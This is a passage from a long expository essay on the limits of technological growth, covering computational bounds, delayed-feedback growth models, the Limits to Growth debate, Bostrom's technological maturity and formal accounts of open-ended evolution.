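| Chip technology | 6 | 65% | Many months to print new chips |
| Chip production | 5 on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's energy | 80% | Years to build factories |

All three loops together have room for about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy.

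These figures differ in how much physics goes into them. The figure for chip production is based on the energy supply. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, which accounts for the extra nine orders of magnitude. The figure for chip technology is based on Landauer's limit. Forethought expects about two orders of magnitude from the current kind of chip and six if chips approach that limit, but notes that reversible computing might go further.

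The software estimate is the largest and has the least basis in physics. Like Davidson and Houlden, Forethought adds the gap between AI and human learning, which it puts at five orders of magnitude, to the room for improvement beyond human learning, which it puts at a very uncertain seven. No known law gives the minimum number of calculations needed to learn something as broad as a human education.

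The same gap matters in Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, who use limits on resources to show when AI capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. They assume that capability, I, obeys:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the fastest rate of improvement the available hardware could support. It is the smallest of three caps, set by power, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth for moving data in and out. The power cap equals the number of bits that can be erased per second, which Landauer's limit gives from the wattage, times the most capability that one erased bit can add. The other factor, Φ(I), is how strongly existing capability multiplies further improvement.

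Jafari and colleagues' theorem rules out a singularity if φ stays finite and the integral of dI/Φ(I), taken up to infinity, is infinite. The second requirement, called the Osgood condition, means in practice that Φ grows about linearly or more slowly. The result depends heavily on it. If φ never exceeds 0.1, capability grows at most exponentially when Φ(I) is I, but when Φ(I) is I², the same cap allows the familiar equation that reaches infinity in year ten. Jafari and colleagues say that strong enough feedback through algorithms can produce a singularity "even with frozen resources". A power cap therefore rules out a singularity only if the usefulness of each joule doesn't grow too quickly as AI improves, and Landauer's limit doesn't settle whether it does.

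A further problem is that capability can't become infinite on the proposed scale, whatever happens to power or algorithms. The scale measures capability by how close a system's errors come to the lowest possible level, so a system with the fewest possible errors has the highest possible score.

### From bounded computation to bounded technology

The argument from physics to a ceiling on technology has two premises:

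1. A civilisation can carry out only a finite amount of computation.
2. A finite amount of computation can support only a finite level of technology.

It follows that technology has a ceiling. Krauss and Starkman's work supports the first premise, if dark energy is constant and we set aside endless repetition. The second premise depends on what "level of technology" means, so physics alone does not establish it.

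If technology is measured by the number of different inventions that people ever make, it is hard to deny that it has a limit. Recording an invention takes at least one bit, so there could be no more than about 10^120 of them. This limit hardly constrains growth in the foreseeable future, since one invention every second since the Big Bang would come to only about 4 × 10^17.

If it means performance, the premise may fail, because a finite design can sometimes score without limit, for instance on tasks completed per failure. If it means value, the premise needs the further claim about what physical minds can value, and even then the upper limit is unknown.

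The best-known dissenter is the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge can grow without limit. In his view, people can achieve anything that the laws of nature don't forbid, if they know how. They mainly need good explanations, and an explanation's reach depends little on its length. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line and applies to every planet, including those nobody has found. Deutsch also thinks that no one can predict the content of future knowledge, so he dismisses forecasts that discoveries will run out as prophecy.

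This is a strong objection to measuring technology in bits or operations, but a weaker one to the existence of a ceiling, because a civilisation with n bits of memory can write down at most 2^n different explanations of that length, however widely each one applies. Knowledge can grow forever only if memory and computation can too.

Deutsch accepts that this depends on physics. He suggests that people might one day harness dark energy, collecting it over ever greater distances to power computation that gets slower but never stops. Ord's limits count against this plan if dark energy is constant. Nothing that drifts more than about 17.3 billion light years away could ever return, and Ord notes that this seems to rule out schemes for endless computation that need ever-larger structures.

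## What a boundary implies about the path of growth

If some measure of technology has a ceiling, whether set by physics or by a more immediate limit, a few facts about the measure's path follow from that alone. But most of what people infer from a ceiling also depends on assumptions about how strongly growth feeds on itself and how the limit slows it down.

### What follows from a ceiling alone

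A quantity that has a ceiling and never falls must converge on a single value, which is the lowest of all the ceilings that hold for it. The quantity eventually passes every value below that lowest ceiling, because otherwise one of those values would be a lower ceiling. It can't fall back below a value it has passed, so it converges on the lowest ceiling. A quantity that can fall may have a ceiling and still not converge. The logistic map at r = 3.9, for example, has a ceiling but keeps rising and falling without settling on a single value.

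Acceleration can't be permanent either. If the quantity is now at A and the ceiling is K, its future gains can't total more than K − A. With 40 units of room, a process that gains one unit this year can go at most 40 years without its annual gain falling. But the gains could come in bursts, with longer and longer pauses between them, rather than shrink smoothly.

Exponential growth at a rate g ends within ln(K/A)/g years. At 2% a year, a ceiling a thousand times the present level allows about 345 years of growth, and one a million times the present level allows 691. Karnofsky's 8,200 years came from the same calculation with a ceiling of around 10^70 times the present level. Irregular growth is also limited, since its average rate over T years can't exceed ln(K/A)/T. If there is room for a thousandfold increase, growth over the next 10,000 years can average at most 0.07% a year.

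A limit on a running total is stricter than a limit on a level. If a mine holds 1,000 tonnes of ore, extraction can't continue forever at ten tonnes a year or any other steady rate, and must eventually fall towards zero. Krauss and Starkman's limit applies to the total of all future computation, so if they are right, computation per year can't level off permanently above zero.

### What does not follow

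A ceiling doesn't determine when growth slows. A quantity with a ceiling of 100 could start at 1, double every year until it reached 64 and then stop, or it could slow down from the first year and take millennia to reach 64. A ceiling also doesn't make the growth curve symmetrical, since a Gompertz curve can have the same ceiling as a symmetrical logistic curve and still be asymmetrical.

A plateau need not be stable, even if the quantity approached it steadily for a long time. Take the equation:

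dA/dt = (1 − A)²(3 − A)

Growth is positive on both sides of A = 1, but it slows almost to a halt as A rises from zero towards 1, so an observer would probably conclude that 1 was the ceiling. If a disturbance lowers A to 0.9, A creeps back towards 1, but if a disturbance raises it to 1.1, it goes on to 3.

### How little a distant ceiling says about dates

If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A takes 1 − 1/K units of time to reach a level K. It takes 0.9 units to reach 10 and 0.999999 to reach a million. The table compares this with exponential growth and with growth that feeds back more weakly.

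| Ceiling | Time with dA/dt = √A | Time with dA/dt = A | Time with dA/dt = A² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1 million | 1,998 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| 1 trillion | 2 million | 27.6 | 0.999999999999 |

Each tenfold increase in the ceiling delays reaching it by 2.3 units of time under exponential growth and by almost nothing under explosive growth. If one unit is ten years, raising the ceiling from a million to a trillion adds about 20 million years in the weak case, 138 years in the exponential case and five minutes in the explosive case.

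The time at which an explosive process reaches its ceiling therefore depends almost entirely on its growth law. If growth is 10% slower than estimated, the ten years become eleven, a far larger change than any error about a distant ceiling would cause. Someone who knew exactly when the process would reach its ceiling would also know almost nothing about how high the ceiling was. All this assumes that the growth law holds up to the ceiling, and delays in the feedback could easily make it fail sooner.

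Lincoln Gordon of the research institute Resources for the Future drew a similar distinction in *Limits to the Growth Debate* (1976). He called it incontrovertible that economic growth has ultimate limits, but "unproven and unprovable" that strict physical limits are imminent. He thought that debating whether limits exist was sterile. Predicting when a limit will constrain growth, or even the general shape of the path, requires a model of how growth responds as the limit gets close.

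### Smooth approach

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), written by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, lists several ways a growing population can meet a limit. It may level off smoothly, or it may overshoot and die back, perhaps with oscillations. It may also overshoot and damage whatever supports it, which lowers the limit.

A quantity approaches a limit smoothly only if the restraint on its growth depends on its current level. In the ordinary logistic equation, the per-capita growth rate depends on the current population and falls to zero at the carrying capacity, K, so a population that starts below K does not overshoot it.

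### Overshoot and oscillation

A delay in the brake supplies something like momentum. In 1948 the ecologist George Evelyn Hutchinson noticed the effect in water fleas. The size of a brood depends on how much food there was when the eggs formed, and by the time they hatch, other newborns may already have taken the remaining food. Hutchinson therefore changed one term of the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(t)[1 − A(t − τ)/K]

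With the delay, how much growth slows depends on the level of A τ years earlier. When A reaches K, that earlier level is still below K, so A keeps growing and peaks exactly τ years after crossing K. It can't grow faster than the rate k in that time, so a path that starts below K can rise above K, but never above K × e^(kτ).

What happens next depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay. *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006), a survey of such models, gives the thresholds for this product as 1/e and π/2. The middle column of the table converts them into delays for a population that could grow by 15% a year.

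| Growth rate × delay | Delay at 15% growth | Path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/e (0.37) | Under 2.5 years | Approaches K without oscillating |
| Between 1/e and π/2 | 2.5 to 10.5 years | Swings above and below K, with the swings dying away |
| Above π/2 (1.57) | Over 10.5 years | Cycles around K forever |

In Ruan's simulations at this growth rate, the population settles when the delay is 8 years and cycles when it is 11.

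Both thresholds come from the equation for a small gap X between A and K, dX/dt = −kX(t − τ). X can shrink without oscillating only if it can follow a curve of the form e^(−st). Substituting this curve into the equation gives k = s × e^(−sτ). The right-hand side is at most 1/(eτ), so a solution exists only if kτ is at most 1/e. X can cycle without growing or shrinking if it follows a sine wave, which works when the delay is a quarter of the wave's period and kτ is π/2. The cycle at this threshold therefore lasts four delays, or about 42 years in the example.

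This calculation covers only small gaps. In 1955 the mathematician Edward Wright proved that the population settles from any positive starting value if kτ is at most 1.5, and he conjectured that the same holds up to π/2. According to *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025), a proof using 78 days of computer processing time extended the result to 1.5706. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) proved the conjecture for the remaining interval, which is about 0.0002 wide.

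Liz (2014), in *Delayed Logistic Population Models Revisited*, explains that every path of this equation is bounded and ends at a resting point or in a regular cycle, never in chaos, even when kτ is above π/2. He also shows that removing a fixed share of the population each year has the same effect on stability as slower growth. With 15% growth and a delay of 11 years, removing 1% a year lowers kτ from 1.65 to 1.54, which is below π/2, so the cycles die away and the population settles at 93% of K.

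The faster the growth, the shorter the delay needed to cause lasting cycles. At 2% growth, the brake can lag by 78 years before they begin, but at 30% growth it can lag by only five. A brake that is partly immediate tolerates longer delays. If a quarter of it responds to the present level, lasting cycles begin only when kτ exceeds about 2.7. If at least half of it does, Ruan's results imply that no delay, however long, causes lasting cycles.

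In the best-known test, the entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept a laboratory population of Australian sheep blowflies for nearly two years and saw regular cycles of 35 to 40 days. Hutchinson's equation reproduces these cycles only with a delay of about nine days, but a blowfly takes about 15 days to develop. A later model by William Gurney and colleagues, which treats births and adult deaths separately, gives the correct 15 days. Delayed feedback explained the oscillations well, but Hutchinson's equation was too simple.

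### Overshoot and collapse

Growth can oscillate around a limit only if the limit remains in place after being exceeded. Deer without predators often graze so heavily that the soil erodes, and the land can then feed fewer deer. *The Limits to Growth* applied this idea to the world economy. Its computer model, World3, connects population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources through about a hundred causal links.

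In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in how people behave, industry grows exponentially and uses up the most accessible resources. Extracting what is left takes more and more capital, which leaves less to invest. Eventually investment can't replace the machinery that wears out, and industry shrinks. Farms and hospitals that depend on industrial supplies decline with it. Population keeps rising for a while, because birth rates take time to adjust, and then falls.

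The standard run starts with enough resources to last 250 years at 1970 rates of use. If use grows by 4% a year, that supply lasts only 60 years, and doubling it adds just 16 more. When the team doubled the supply in the model, growth still ended in collapse, this time from pollution.

Output can also exceed a sustainable level for a long time before catastrophe, because pollution builds up slowly. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) considers a pollutant that becomes catastrophic above a certain concentration and that nature removes at a constant percentage rate. These assumptions imply a maximum sustainable output. If nature removes 1/120 of the pollutant each year, roughly his figure for carbon dioxide, an economy at twice that output would take 83 years to reach the catastrophic level, starting with none of the pollutant.

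The Club of Rome team claimed that the structure of the feedback loops determines whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, and that the exact numbers mostly affect the timing. They called the timing of events in the standard run "not meaningful", but were confident that without major changes, growth in population and industry would stop within a century.

### The economists' objection

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected that the structure was wrong because it left out continuing technological progress and gave industry too little scope to replace scarce resources with plentiful ones. He demonstrated this with a much smaller model, in which land is fixed, population grows by 1% a year, and the use of natural resources falls by 0.5% a year as they run down. Without technological progress, living standards decline forever. But productivity growth of only 0.25% a year offsets the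 combined drag, and any faster rate makes living standards rise forever. Productivity in developed countries had historically grown by 1% to 2% a year.

This result itself depends on an assumption in Nordhaus's production function, that people can make any amount of output from a tiny amount of resources if they have enough capital and technology. If each unit of output needs some minimum amount of a resource that technology can't reduce to zero, output has to dwindle along with the resource. Market prices don't solve this problem because, as Nordhaus says, they can signal absolute scarcity but not prevent it. He concluded that theory alone couldn't settle the argument, and that people would have to measure progress, substitution and the drag from resources.

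Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, replies that the critics overlooked World3's more optimistic scenarios. In one of these, from the 2004 version of the model, technology improves by 4% a year, but growth still ends because the technology becomes too expensive. This answers the charge that nobody had tried adding technological progress, but the disagreement is then about how fast the costs of new technology rise, which the modellers also had to assume.

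### Comparing the model with history

Herrington compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version. Counting ties, the scenario with rapid technological progress fit best on seven variables, the one with doubled resources on six, the standard run on four, and one in which society deliberately stops growing on three. Growth halts within about a decade in both of the leading scenarios, followed by collapse in the one with doubled resources and a moderate decline in the one with rapid technological progress.

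These counts are weak evidence about which path the world is on. The two leading scenarios barely differ before 2020, and most of the data Herrington used ended earlier. She notes that a few more years of data could change the ranking. A close fit during growth mainly confirms that World3 describes growth well.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model itself, using a computer to vary 35 of its parameters to match about 50 years of data. This reduced the overall error by 18% compared with the standard run. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses between 2024 and 2030, again because of resource depletion.

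Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The average lifetime of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The share of people in the labour force came out at 102%. The fit to human welfare got worse, although the total fit improved. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model applies only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. The collapse is therefore the part of the model that these data test least. It remains a coherent account of how growth could end, but the model's fit to the rising curves can't establish that a collapse will follow.

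### Endless fluctuation

A limited process can also fluctuate forever with no regular cycle. Nordhaus gives an example with only the Malthusian loop between population and income, and a one-generation delay while children grow up to be workers. The model reduces to the logistic map. Output per person settles into a regular cycle for one choice of the model's two coefficients and is chaotic when they are slightly larger. It grows roughly exponentially at first in both cases, so early growth can't be used to predict which will follow.

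In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Gomes, 2006), technology itself fluctuates. The model has two research sectors that need each other, much as a firm's new computers are of little use until it trains its staff and reorganises its work. When one sector gets ahead, customers and governments lose interest in its inventions and its research becomes less productive, while the sector that is behind gets a boost. Without these effects, technology in both sectors settles at a fixed ratio to human capital (people's skills and knowledge), which grows at a steady rate.

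With them, the correction can be too strong. If both ratios start at 26, with the parameters of Gomes's main example, then over the next four periods one sector's ratio goes to 29.6, 22.3, 34.7 and 25.3, while the other's goes to 24.7, 27.1, 22.1 and 24.9. The sectors keep overtaking each other and never settle into a pattern. The model does push towards a particular condition, equality between the sectors, but so strongly that they keep overshooting it.

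Gomes calls this "bounded technological progress", but only the ratio of technology to human capital is bounded. Technology itself grows without limit, at the same average rate as human capital. The bound therefore limits how fast technology grows in the long run, but technology has no final state.

Gomes notes that the results depend on the formula he chose for the penalty, and that formula is severe. In his main example, a lead of 0.8 in the ratio, about 3%, is enough to make a sector's research output negative. If human capital grows by 5% per period, the ratio's fall from 29.6 to 22.3 means the sector loses about a fifth of its technology in one period. Real industries abandon and forget techniques, but rarely on that scale, so the model is better evidence that bounded progress can fluctuate forever than that it does so in real economies.

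## Technological maturity and open-ended change

If people never lose a technological capability and only a limited number are possible, the number they have must level off, either close to the maximum or far below it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that if development continues for long enough, it will end up close to the maximum, a condition he calls technological maturity. Other researchers study open-ended change, in which a process keeps producing new kinds of things without settling or repeating. Whether maturity would end open-ended change depends on what has to stop for that change to count as over.

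### What maturity fixes

In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom defined technological maturity as having capabilities that give a civilisation close to the highest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. This definition leaves open how the civilisation uses those capabilities. As Bostrom noted in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it in any particular way, or at all. A civilisation able to fill the galaxy with cities could live in villages instead. If it has 100 separate capabilities and can use or ignore each one, there are 2^100 possible patterns of use, or about 10^30.

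Bostrom's case for pursuing maturity depends on this openness. In an overview of existential risk, Goff (2025) explains that the case starts from uncertainty about values. If people don't yet know what is worth doing, they should keep their options open, which for Bostrom means pursuing maturity. The argument would make little sense if maturity also determined how people lived. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a civilisation that has safely reached maturity. Nobody needs to work for any practical purpose, and people can alter human nature as they like, but they still have to decide how to spend their days.

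### The completion conjecture

A definition of maturity doesn't imply that anyone will reach it. Bostrom therefore proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He noted that this could be false if a technology were physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried, or if people could develop it but never did, even though other research continued.

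The conjecture describes an attractor, since civilisations with different histories would end up with the same capabilities without needing to be steered there. This is much stronger than the claim that physics sets a ceiling on capabilities. But the conjecture is about obtaining capabilities, whereas maturity requires having most of them at once. People can lose capabilities they have obtained, as European builders lost the Roman method of making concrete for centuries.

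To expect maturity, one also has to accept some premises about the route:

1. There is enough time to develop even the difficult technologies.
2. No catastrophe or lasting restraint stops development first.
3. Different routes of research lead to the same capabilities.

### Is there enough time?

Bostrom argues that difficulty delays a technology but does not prevent it if people can divide the work into feasible steps. The exception would be a technology that works only when every part is right, with no earlier sign of progress.

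Suppose a machine has 100 parts, each with two possible designs, only one of which works. If engineers can test the parts separately, they need at most 200 tests. If they can test only the whole machine, and a failure doesn't reveal which part is wrong, they may have to try 2^100 designs. At a billion tests a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. A machine with 400 parts has about 2.6 × 10^120 possible designs, roughly twice Krauss and Starkman's limit on all future computation. Such a machine would be physically possible but out of reach if blind search were the only way to find it.

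Engineers usually don't have to test every possible design, because understanding why one works lets them rule out most of the others. Bostrom also points out that search barriers of this kind could hold humanity near its present level only if they blocked biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence alike, which he finds unlikely. A few blocked technologies would make the conjecture strictly false but might not prevent maturity, since maturity only requires getting close to the maximum.

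### Catastrophe and restraint

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He calls a condition posthuman if it differs radically from ours in at least one respect, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. He uses "plateau" for futures in which technology levels off short of that condition. A civilisation that levelled off at technological maturity would normally count as posthuman, but a civilisation could be posthuman and still be far from maturity.

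The premises about time and catastrophe are in tension, because the longer a hard invention takes, the more likely a catastrophe is to happen first. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is about 1 in 22,000.

A civilisation has a chance of surviving forever only if its risk of extinction per century falls quickly enough. If the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, extinction is eventually certain. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is exactly one half. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect the risk to fall. People might settle other planets, or superintelligent machines might help them plan. The dangerous technologies may also all arrive within a few hundred years, so a civilisation that survived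 this period would face less risk afterwards.

He applies similar reasoning to recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Every cycle carries some chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough to a posthuman condition. Unless that chance shrinks fast enough, the pattern is certain to break eventually. This future would need a carefully calibrated mechanism, something like a governor, to hold civilisation within such a narrow band.

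Bostrom later suggested that development might itself cause the catastrophe. The astronomer Milan Ćirković quotes his "vulnerable world hypothesis" in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. Under this hypothesis, continued development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless preventive policing and global governance greatly improve. The completion conjecture could then be true even if nobody ever reached maturity, because it applies only while development continues.

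Restraint would have to be global and permanent to cause a plateau. It could fail if one country continued in secret, or if a generation ten thousand years from now changed its mind. Bostrom adds that the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might itself make life posthuman. But avoiding a single technology requires far less than stopping all of them, and avoiding one forever could make the conjecture false even if all other research continued.

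### Different routes to the same capabilities

Scholars of technology have long debated technological determinism, roughly the view that technology follows its own logic and shapes society accordingly. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on scale. Within one workshop or one decade, people's choices strongly affect what engineers build. Over centuries, competition narrows those choices, because a society that rejects a militarily or economically useful technology risks domination by one that adopts it. Dafoe called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". It could push technology in a direction that nobody chose, creating an attractor without anyone setting a target.

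Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology, because leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to support policies that encourage it. This supports only part of the third premise. Most states adopt technology invented abroad, so faster adoption doesn't necessarily mean more invention. Competition also favours technology that helps the competitors, so it puts little pressure on anyone to cure a rare disease. Under a single world government, competition between states might disappear.

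The economist Matt Clancy sets out the case for strong path dependence in his essay *Are technologies inevitable*. Existing technologies can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and researchers explore these combinations haphazardly. The few combinations that get an early lead, often by luck, tend to keep it. But he also suggests that the number of combinations may not matter if only a small fraction are useful, since different researchers could then end up finding the same ones.

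Path dependence among devices is compatible with the conjecture. In Arthur's example, petrol cars beat steam cars, but people could still drive. Bostrom expects people to reach a neglected capability eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route take very little effort. A counterexample would be a capability with only one route to it, which an early choice permanently closed off. For instance, a civilisation might burn the only fuel that could have powered a necessary step. That is conceivable, but we can't learn how often it happens from the history of rival designs for the same job.

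### The Omega Point

Nothing in Bostrom's conjecture or Dafoe's mechanism steers technology towards a final state. The Omega Point is a theory in which something does.

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held, in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), that evolution tends towards greater complexity and consciousness, and that human minds will finally unite at a point he called Omega. He believed Omega already exists and draws evolution towards itself. Part of his argument is that the Earth is a sphere with a limited surface, so people who spread across it eventually meet and press against one another, whereas on an endless plain they might have drifted apart forever.

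The roundness of the Earth can explain crowding, but crowded people may unite, trade or fight. Teilhard's final unity depends on his separate belief that Omega attracts them, so his argument assumes the outcome instead of deriving it from the Earth's limits.

The physicist Frank Tipler gave the Omega Point a physical meaning in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). In his theory, the universe collapses faster in some directions than in others, which gives life a growing supply of energy. Life uses this energy to think ever faster and fits infinitely many thoughts into the finite time that remains, much as Solomonoff fitted infinitely many doublings into four years. Life has to steer the collapse to keep every part of the universe in contact with every other, so Tipler's Omega Point is a target state in the strict sense.

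Tipler assumed a target state by postulating that life goes on forever, then worked out what the universe must be like for that to be possible. His theory requires the universe to collapse. Its accelerating expansion counts against this, although a few of the futures that fit the recent DESI data include a collapse.

### Why finite systems repeat

Open-endedness is harder to define than maturity. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) note in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* that researchers have no agreed definition of it. They also note that it isn't clear whether unbounded evolution is physically possible, since real systems have finite space, time and resources.

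A row of n switches, each on or off, illustrates the difficulty. It has 2^n possible states. Suppose a fixed rule determines each state from the one before, and nothing outside the row interferes. After 2^n steps, the sequence contains 2^n + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one must have occurred twice. The rule produces the same sequence after each occurrence, so the row repeats a cycle forever, though the cycle may be a single state. The row need not return to its starting state unless the rule is reversible.

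The table shows the longest possible wait if the row changes once a second.

| Switches | Possible states | Longest time before a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 34 years |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 36 million years |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years |

A row that counts upwards in binary takes the full time, because it goes through every state before starting again. Most rules repeat much sooner. For a rule chosen at random, the average number of steps before the first repeat is about 1.25 times the square root of the number of states. With 100 switches, this gives 45 million years.

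The proof requires the system to be closed and deterministic and to have finitely many states. A row of switches that gained a new switch whenever it ran out of states would never have to repeat. But Bostrom points out that even a system with infinitely many states may have only finitely many that anyone could tell apart, so its history could still seem to repeat.

### Outlasting the recurrence time

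Adams and colleagues use this limit in a test for open-ended evolution, which requires both unbounded evolution and innovation. They divide a system into two interacting parts, which they call the organism and the environment, though the organism could equally be a technology. The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states or its rules go without repeating for longer than the recurrence time, which is the longest an isolated system of the same size can go without repeating. It shows innovation if no isolated system with a fixed rule could produce its sequence of states.

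The second condition excludes trivial cases. In a row of a thousand switches that follows one fixed rule, a group of seven may not repeat for a very long time, but only because changes keep arriving from the rest of the row.

Adams and colleagues tested three ways of changing an organism's rule. Each organism was a ring of three to seven cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The rule set each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. In the first version, the organism's next rule depended on its own cells, its current rule and the cells of a separate environment. In the second, the organism copied its rule from the environment. In the third, random noise altered the rule at every step. The table gives the share of sampled runs that passed both tests.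 For the first version, it covers runs in which the environment was as wide as the organism.

| Organism's cells | Steps to outlast | Organism and environment set the rule | Environment sets the rule | Noise alters the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 0.02% | 42% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.4% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 128 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.0005% |

Organisms that took their rule from the environment alone did best when they were tiny, but their share of open-ended runs fell steeply with size. At eight cells, neither they nor the noisy organisms produced any open-ended runs. The share fell less when the organism's own state helped to set its rule, and larger environments raised it. With an environment two and a half times as wide as the organism, 5.3% of the seven-cell runs were open-ended. Adams and colleagues conclude that only this state-dependent version keeps producing open-ended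 evolution as systems grow.

Technology resembles that version, since each generation of tools changes how people develop the next. But the experiments used very small systems, and the innovation test was easy to pass. Over 99% of runs in the second and third versions passed it, partly because the comparison covered only rules that use a cell's two nearest neighbours. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a wider comparison would probably lower that figure.

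"Unbounded" also has a limited meaning here. Describing a seven-cell organism and its seven-cell environment takes 22 bits, 14 for the cells and eight for the organism's rule, so the pair must repeat within 2^22 steps, or about 4.2 million. The organism can exceed its own recurrence time only because it is part of a larger system, and Adams and colleagues accept that only part of a system can be open-ended in their sense. A technological civilisation could pass the test because it is part of a larger universe, even if the universe as a whole eventually repeated.

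### Possibilities that nobody can list

We could count the states of the switches because we knew in advance what they were. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue that this is impossible for the evolution of life. Physicists must choose variables, such as position and momentum, to define the space of possible states before they can write equations for a path through it. In evolution, the variables that matter include the functions of body parts, and new functions keep appearing.

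One example from Longo and colleagues is the swim bladder, which evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some of these lungs, leaving a sac that held both water and air. The sac could evolve into an organ that lets a fish float at a constant depth. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside them. Longo and colleagues think nobody could list in advance every use that a body part might come to have, so nobody can write down the laws of motion for evolution.

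Their paper is about biology, but inventors reuse things in a similar way. Engineers developed the magnetron for radar, and microwave ovens now use it to heat food. A list of the magnetron's uses written in 1940 would be very unlikely to include cooking.

One reply is that it is much easier to list physical arrangements than to list their uses. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20^200 possible proteins of length 200, or about 10^260. Longo and colleagues say that the universe couldn't make them all in 10^39 times its present age. Even so, a very short program could in principle list them in alphabetical order, though it couldn't mark which ones would be useful, or for what. The argument therefore concerns what we can say about functions in advance, and doesn't show that the number of physical states is unlimited. Longo and colleagues allow that molecules might pass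 through every possible arrangement in infinite time.

Ćirković takes a more optimistic view of technology, although he isn't responding to their argument. He thinks it "must always be mappable", because engineers develop and test it in discrete steps and can usually justify each step in terms of established or neighbouring technologies. He compares mapping technology to car repair, which seems hopeless to someone who doesn't know what the parts do but is routine for a mechanic. The comparison is weak, because the mechanic has a map of a car that already exists. Engineers may be able to explain each step after taking it even if they couldn't have listed the steps beforehand.

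If nobody can list the uses of technology, the meaning of "every important basic capability" becomes less clear, because importance depends on use. The natural fix is to define maturity in physical terms, such as energy captured or operations per joule, which can have maxima regardless of what people use them for. Different paths can also lead to similar results even when the possibilities can't be listed. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar eyes.

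### What no program can predict

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove a limit on predicting open-ended processes. They consider a system that follows a program, has infinitely many possible states, and repeatedly becomes adapted to its environment. They call the system adapted if a short program could compute the environment from the system's state.

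They first define open-ended evolution as complexity that keeps reaching new highs. If complexity means the length of a thing's shortest description, even a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on would qualify, because only finitely many numbers have descriptions below any given length. They therefore use measures that give low scores to both very regular strings and random ones, which contain no useful structure. They also require that complexity doesn't keep dropping back to a low level. They call the result strong open-ended evolution.

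They prove that if a system's adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no program can list all the times at which the system becomes adapted, or even infinitely many of them. A program also can't reliably recognise each adaptation as it happens, because recording those adaptations would produce the list.

The proof assumes that such a program exists. To reconstruct the millionth adapted state, we would then need only the program and the number one million. For infinitely many positions in the list, the digits of the position are effectively random, so they contribute almost no complexity of the relevant kind. Nearly all the complexity of the states at those positions must come from the program, which never changes. Complexity would therefore keep dropping back to almost the same level, which strong open-ended evolution rules out.

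The theorem doesn't establish that any real process is like this. A closed deterministic system with finitely many states is predictable in principle, since one can run a copy until it repeats, even if that takes 2^100 steps. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give an example of strong open-ended evolution, but no program could carry it out. Each stage requires finding which of the programs within a certain range runs longest before stopping, and no general method can determine which programs stop. Strong open-ended evolution would also require unlimited memory, because its states need ever longer descriptions.

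### Novelty after capability levels off

A civilisation can keep producing new things after its technological capabilities stop growing. Pianos have had 88 keys since the 1880s, and composers still write new music for them. Ignoring rhythm and chords, the keys allow about 2.8 × 10^19 different sequences of ten notes. A technologically mature civilisation would similarly have a fixed set of capabilities to combine, but far more of them than a piano has keys.

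Another sonata may not count as a new kind of thing. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* reports that Bostrom is unsure whether a person who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate. He suggests that people who ran out could slightly change what they find interesting. This resembles the simulations by Adams and colleagues, in which changing the rules lets a sequence continue past the limit for any fixed rule. But a finite mind can hold only finitely many standards of interest, so changing them only delays the end of novelty.

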